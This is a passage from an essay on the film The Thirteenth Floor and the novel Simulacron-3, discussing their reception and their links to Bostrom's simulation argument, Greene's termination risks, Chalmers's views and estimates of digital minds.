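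| Decisive evidence | The contact unit's escape, then Jinx's account | Einstein's escape, then Eva's account | The wireframe edge |
| Number of levels | Three | Three | Three, with a hint of a fourth |
| Ending | Jinx exchanges the two Halls, and the operator dies | Eva exchanges the two Stillers; the last image is a corpse | McBain shoots David; Hall wakes in 2024 and the picture switches off |

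### In the shadow of The Matrix

*The Thirteenth Floor* opened in the United States on 28 May 1999, two months after *The Matrix* and soon after David Cronenberg's *eXistenZ*. Savlov (1999) reviewed it that day as the third film in a row about false realities. It cost $16 million and took $18.5 million worldwide, which would hardly have covered its costs after cinemas took their share. On Rotten Tomatoes, 29% of 63 reviews are positive, and cinema audiences gave it a D+. Bad timing explains part of this, but reviewers also complained of a poor script and a confusing plot, and the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction also criticises the stiff direction of the actors.

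In *The Matrix*, people lie in pods with wires attached, and the hero wakes by getting his own body back. In *The Thirteenth Floor*, Hall is part of the program, so he has no body to get back. His world is therefore much closer to the simulation hypothesis as Galouye's novel pictures it. An essay for the two films' 25th anniversary, reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation, argues that *The Thirteenth Floor* may represent the hypothesis better than *The Matrix* does.

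The film's best-known admirer is the Slovenian philosopher Slavoj Žižek, who, according to *Looking Back on the Horrors of Simulation in ‘The Thirteenth Floor’*, publicly defended it and thought it better than *The Matrix* at exploring the consequences of the simulation hypothesis. This report is second-hand, and no text in which he says so himself has been found. His *Ideology Reloaded* discusses the first two *Matrix* films at length without mentioning Rusnak's film.

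His complaints about *The Matrix* do make the preference plausible. He calls the film's explanation that the machines keep humans for energy meaningless, since the machines could easily have found a more reliable source. In a 1999 article quoted in Willis's *‘Hey! What Did You Do to the World?’*, he also guessed that a sequel would reveal the ruined "real" world of *The Matrix* to be the product of another matrix. The sequels did not quite do that, but Rusnak's film had already put one simulation inside another.

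## The novel and later arguments about simulated worlds and minds

*The Thirteenth Floor* did poorly in cinemas, but it was cited in the philosophical debate about simulated worlds. On 13 March 2001 the economist Robin Hanson announced an essay called *How To Live In A Simulation* (2001). He wrote that the idea had lately been popular in film and fiction, giving *The Thirteenth Floor* and *The Matrix* as examples, but that he had never seen anyone take it seriously enough to ask how a person should then live. In a note at the end of the essay, he credits such films as an indirect inspiration and a paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom as the immediate one.

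Hanson names Rusnak's film but not the novel behind it, so the link to Galouye is indirect. Nothing comparable connects Galouye with Bostrom, whose paper became much better known. The reference list in Bostrom's 2001 draft of *Are You Living In a Computer Simulation?* contains no fiction. In *The Simulation Argument FAQ* (2025), Bostrom says the argument came out of his doctoral work on probability and his thinking about future technology, and that he worked out its structure one evening during a trip to the gym. He mentions no novel or film there.

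Hanson notes that the heroes of the films find specific clues that their world is false, whereas his readers know only that theirs might be. He argues that this possibility should still affect their decisions, since a sensible person weighs all the worlds she might be living in. If simulations often end early, she should live more for today. If the people who run them like to be entertained, she should be entertaining, and if they visit in the role of famous people, she should keep the famous people around her happy. He also expects simulations with visitors to have boundaries in space, much like the place where the landscape stops in Rusnak's film.

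Hanson's least attractive advice is to care less about others, because many of them may be crude fakes, like extras in a crowd scene. This would be a mistake in Galouye's city, where all 10,000 inhabitants are conscious. Bostrom thinks Hanson's points may be sound but are weak and partly offset by other considerations. He advises people in a simulation to brush their teeth, get enough sleep and be kind.

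### Bostrom's argument from counting

Bostrom published the final version of his paper in 2003. It concerns "ancestor-simulations", in which an advanced civilization simulates the whole mental history of people like its own ancestors. He argues that at least one of three things must be true:

1. Almost all civilizations like ours die out before they can run such simulations.
2. Almost none of those that could run them in large numbers want to.
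3. We are almost certainly living in a simulation.

The argument works only if computed minds can be conscious. Bostrom assumes that a computer would produce experience if it copied the processes of a human brain in enough detail, for example neuron by neuron. This is a weaker assumption than that any program that behaves like a person is conscious. Galouye takes it for granted that simulated people are conscious. Anyone who rejects the assumption can reject the argument, because a person who knows that she is conscious would then also know that she isn't simulated.

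Bostrom's argument also requires that the simulations use little of the available computing power. He estimates that simulating all of human mental history would take roughly 10^32 to 10^35 operations, and that a computer with the mass of a large planet could perform 10^42 operations per second. Such a machine could simulate that history in less than a ten-millionth of a second. It would save computation by leaving out the inside of the Earth and filling in microscopic detail only when somebody looked.

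The rest is arithmetic. Let p be the fraction of civilizations that survive to the advanced stage, N the average number of ancestor-simulations that an advanced civilization runs, and H the average number of people who live in a civilization before that stage. The fraction of all people with experiences like ours who are simulated is then

pNH / (pNH + H)

H cancels, which leaves pN / (pN + 1). If there are 1,000 simulated populations for every unsimulated one of the same size, the simulated fraction is 1000/1001, or about 99.9%.

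Bostrom splits N into the fraction of advanced civilizations that are interested in running simulations and the average number that each of those runs. This shows why his first two alternatives have to be so extreme. Suppose, again only as an illustration, that one civilization in a hundred survives, one in a hundred of the survivors is interested, and each of those runs a million simulations. There would still be 100 simulated populations for each unsimulated one, and 99% of people would be simulated. To bring that figure below half, fewer than one civilization in a million would have to both survive and be interested.

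In the last step of the argument, Bostrom thinks that if 99% of people with experiences like yours are simulated, and you can't tell from your experience whether you are one of them, you should be 99% confident that you are. Some philosophers object that a person who sees a real desk has evidence that a simulated person lacks, namely the desk. David Chalmers, in *The Simulation Hypothesis* (2024), answers with a case about zoos. Suppose that in nine countries out of ten, all the zebras in zoos are holograms. Someone looking at a real zebra, in a country she can't distinguish from the others, should still be 90% confident that she is looking at a hologram. The reply seems right, and it shows that this kind of confidence depends heavily on knowing the proportions.

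Nobody knows how likely each of the three alternatives is, and Bostrom doesn't claim to. In the draft he suggests dividing one's belief roughly evenly among them. In *Why Make a Matrix?* (2005) he calls a probability of about 20% reasonable for the simulation hypothesis. By 2025 he was declining to give a number and said only that it had a "substantial probability".

### What Hall's own machine should have told him

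Hall infers that his world is simulated from a colleague's disappearance, his own blackouts and what other people tell him, whereas Bostrom's argument would apply equally to someone who had experienced nothing unusual.

One correspondent told Bostrom about flickering pixels in the bathroom mirror. He replies that even if we do live in a simulation, such reports most likely come from illness, imagination or bad memory, since a simulated brain can malfunction like any other. Anyone able to build a world of conscious people could also hide its faults, by editing the memory of whoever noticed one or by going back a few seconds and running the scene again. Bostrom would probably agree with Collingsworth, who thinks Hall is ill, about Lynch's disappearance. Galouye's plot depends on operators who are skilled enough to rewrite everyone else's memory of Lynch but carelessly miss Hall's.

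Hall's company has built a working simulator, which is also evidence that his own world is simulated, though he hardly uses it that way. Bostrom argues that if the makers of *The Matrix* had built a real one, they should have concluded that they were almost certainly inside one themselves. Building it would have shown them that a civilization can survive long enough to do so and can want to, which counts heavily against his first two alternatives. Hall could have reasoned the same way on the day the simulator first worked, before anybody vanished.

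A single simulator gave Hall only weak grounds for believing that he was simulated himself. If his own world had ten million people, for example, REIN's 10,000 simulated people would be about 0.1% of all the people he knew to exist. With a thousand such simulated cities, the share would be half. He had some reason to expect more simulators, because this one was a commercial product and other firms and politicians would presumably want their own.

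This reasoning has a gap, however. Hall knows that he isn't inside REIN's machine. To conclude anything about himself, he has to treat his world as a fair sample and suppose that people elsewhere, including any who might have made him, build simulators about as readily as his own employers do. This assumption is plausible but far from certain, and Hall would still have needed Jinx to be sure. The Hall of *The Thirteenth Floor* is better placed to reason this way once Jane has told him that his world is one of thousands.

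Another difficulty is that Galouye's operators aren't simulating their ancestors. They use the simulation to collect opinions, and even the seas in their world have different names from those in the simulated one. Bostrom concentrates on ancestor-simulations because he thinks his argument from the number of simulated observers is most secure there, and he is unsure whether it extends to observers who are very unlike one another. This doubt matters little for Hall, because he closely resembles the people in the world above, one of whom has the same body.

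The same reasoning applies more strongly in the world above. Jinx's people run a simulation whose inhabitants have built a simulation of their own, so they know of two simulated worlds. Hall's arrival among them doesn't settle whether their world is also simulated. Bostrom accepts that a person lifted into the simulators' world would learn that he had been simulated. But he also says that Neo, the hero of *The Matrix*, could never be at all confident that he had got out, because an escape can be simulated too.

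### The danger of finding out

In the novel, the operators prepare to erase Hall's world when they can't stop the simulator inside it by other means. Preston Greene argues in *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science* (2020) that people who take the simulation hypothesis seriously should worry about a very similar termination. He sees risks both in building our own simulations and in running experiments to find out whether we are simulated.

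When simulated worlds run simulations of their own, the computer at the bottom has to do all the work. If it runs a billion worlds and each starts running a billion more, and so on, the demand has no limit. Programmers today usually deal with a runaway program by stopping it. The simulators could instead change the program, for instance by making its inhabitants lose interest in simulations, but the altered world would then be a poor guide to whatever the simulators were studying.

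Greene works this out using the example of a scientist called Margaret, who has written a program that would simulate her past life millions of times. The program deletes any simulated Margaret who decides to run it. Margaret wants to see the results, but she may be simulated herself. Greene gives running the program a value of 1 if she is real and −1 if she is simulated, and gives not running it a value of 0. If q is the chance that she is simulated, given that she runs the program, the expected value of running it is (1 − q) − q, or 1 − 2q. Since the other Margarets have the same reasons and will probably choose as she does, her deciding to run it is evidence that millions of them exist. So q is close to 1, the expected value is close to −1, and she should not run the program.

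This calculation treats Margaret's choice as evidence about whether she is simulated, although the choice can't cause her to be. Philosophers who count only what a choice causes get a less stable answer, because running the program looks more dangerous the surer she is that she will run it. Greene thinks the sensible decision is still to refrain.

Fuller and Hall are in roughly Margaret's position when they switch on their machine, though they don't know it. The operators' reason is different, since they are afraid of losing their pollsters and aren't concerned about computing power. *Simulations and Catastrophic Risks* (Saad, 2023) lists several things that might trigger a shutdown, including excessive computing, a loss of research value and the inhabitants' discovery that they are simulated. Hall's world is in danger mostly from the loss of research value.

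Greene's argument about experiments is closer to the novel's other theme, the discovery that the world is simulated. The physicists Silas Beane, Zohreh Davoudi and Martin Savage have proposed looking at high-energy cosmic rays for traces of a grid on which a computer might calculate space. They would learn very little from finding no traces, since a better simulation wouldn't show any. Finding the grid would prove that we are simulated, but it might also ruin the simulation. Researchers who simulate a world war to learn how it affected political systems can't use a world whose people have discovered something that people in the original never could. Greene compares the experiment to checking whether a gun is loaded by playing Russian roulette. He allows one exception, for simulations built to study what people do when they find out.

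Greene also made the argument in a *New York Times* column on 10 August 2019, and several readers commented that it reminded them of *Simulacron-3*. Switchel Philosopher would not be surprised if the novel had influenced Greene, and notes that a reprint came out the day before the column. The reprint can hardly have prompted the column so soon, and Greene's paper does not list the novel in its references.

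The blogger Scott Alexander replied within the month in *Don't Fear The Simulators*, on Slate Star Codex. He argues that anyone who can simulate billions of people can also watch them closely, and so "probably reads the New York Times". The simulators would therefore know about the experiment years ahead and could fake the result. They would presumably be running many worlds, and people in most of them would think of the same test sooner or later, so the simulators could hardly destroy every one. They would probably also be interested in the question themselves, since they might be simulated too. Alexander takes the worry about computing power more seriously, but expects that by the time it matters we will have superintelligent machines to advise us.

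This is a good answer to Greene if the simulators are as capable as Alexander supposes, but Galouye's are less capable. They need an informant, and they resort to murder and riots because they can't quietly correct what people find out. Bostrom agrees with Alexander that simulators could fake the results, but he also agrees with Greene that it would be better not to run a decisive test, if one existed.

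Other philosophers doubt that the discovery would change much. People who learned that they were simulated would still have to end wars and pay rent, so a researcher studying wars or rents would lose little. The novel can't show whether this is right, because the public in Hall's world never finds out. The discovery might disrupt opinion research, which needs people to react naturally, more than most other research.

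Greene exempts philosophical argument from his warning, because people in an unsimulated world would argue in the same way. By this reasoning, the contact unit's telling Hall that his world is simulated need not spoil the simulation, since a contact unit could escape into an unsimulated world and wrongly make the same claim there. But a man could not vanish from an unsimulated world along with everyone's memory of him, so the operators themselves created evidence of the simulation when they deleted Lynch.

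### What the operators owe

Galouye's operators deceive conscious people, edit their memories and can erase the people themselves. How serious the deception is depends partly on whether a simulated world is an illusion, and Chalmers argues that it isn't. In *The Simulation Hypothesis* he defends three claims from his book *Reality+*: if we are in a simulation, the objects around us are real; we can't know that we are not in one; and we can live a good life in one.

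Chalmers argues from physics that simulated objects are real. Physical theories describe how things behave and how they are related, and he takes a photon to be whatever fills the role of a photon in the theory. If a process in a computer fills that role, it is a photon, and the same reasoning applies to tables and streets. The philosopher Terence Horgan objects that we are directly acquainted with space and that nothing in a computer has it. Chalmers replies that physics has already shown that space is not as it looks, yet people are still as tall as we thought.

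If Chalmers is right, Fuller's clue about Zeno proves less than it seems to. A man crossing a simulated street really does cross it, and the crossing consists of changes in circuits. Most of what the people in Hall's city believe about their lives is then true, but they are wrong about Lynch. After the deletion, his colleagues are sure that no such man ever worked with them. That belief is false even by Chalmers's standard, so the editing harms them in a way that living in a simulation does not.

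Chalmers is tempted by the view that a simulated life is roughly as good as an unsimulated one if the two worlds have the same structure and the people in them have corresponding minds. The philosopher Grace Helton worries that this condition might not hold, because simulating one conscious person among mindless copies might take fewer resources or be kinder. She thinks such a life would be very bad. Chalmers agrees, but doubts that many people are living it. If there were a million simulations with one conscious person each and one simulation with a billion, a thousand times as many conscious people would live among other conscious people as without them.

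Galouye's simulated people have real company, so on Chalmers's view their lives could go well. But they lack protection from whoever owns the computer, which Chalmers's comparison does not cover. If anything, his view makes erasing them worse, because a good life is a greater loss than an illusory one. Bostrom remarks that it isn't clearly immoral to create a human race, since most of us are glad that ours exists. An operator could fairly use this to defend starting a simulation but not ending one, just as giving a child a good life does not entitle parents to end that life.

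Saad, a philosopher, offers guesses about how likely such cases are to arise outside fiction. He considers "large-scale social simulations", which model at least tens of thousands of interacting minds, so Galouye's city would be slightly too small. If technological progress continues, he thinks it more than 90% likely that people will run thousands of these simulations within a century for research, entertainment or profit. He puts the chance that simulations with conscious minds will become feasible at only about 60%. If they do, he thinks there is about a 40% chance that people will run them on a large scale without believing that anyone inside is conscious, and about a 60% chance that people will deliberately run conscious simulations on that scale. Both could happen, and he puts the chance of neither at 25%. His figures imply a 45% chance of conscious simulations on a large scale.

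Saad finds simulated research ethically attractive because it could spare human and animal subjects, as REIN promises to spare the public its pollsters. But this is a gain only if the simulated subjects do not suffer. If they do, the experimenter has moved the harm to people who never agreed to take part, and may multiply it by running the same disaster many times to get reliable frequencies. In Galouye's city, only the contact unit knows enough to give or refuse consent, and he tries to leave.

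Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, finds that there could be hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s and billions by 2050. He counts AI systems that show traits such as stable goals, personality and general intelligence, and leaves open whether they are conscious. In his middle estimates, most are companions and assistants for consumers, whose numbers depend on how many humans want one. Participants in simulations have no such limit, so they are one of the two largest groups in his average estimates, which are raised by a few unlikely scenarios with enormous numbers.

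Shiller expects that these participants will probably not have robust, continuous lives, whereas Galouye's characters have careers, friends and years of memories. A participant who exists for a single afternoon has less to lose when the simulation ends, but could still suffer during that afternoon. Saad estimates a fair chance that the people running the simulation would not believe the participants were conscious.
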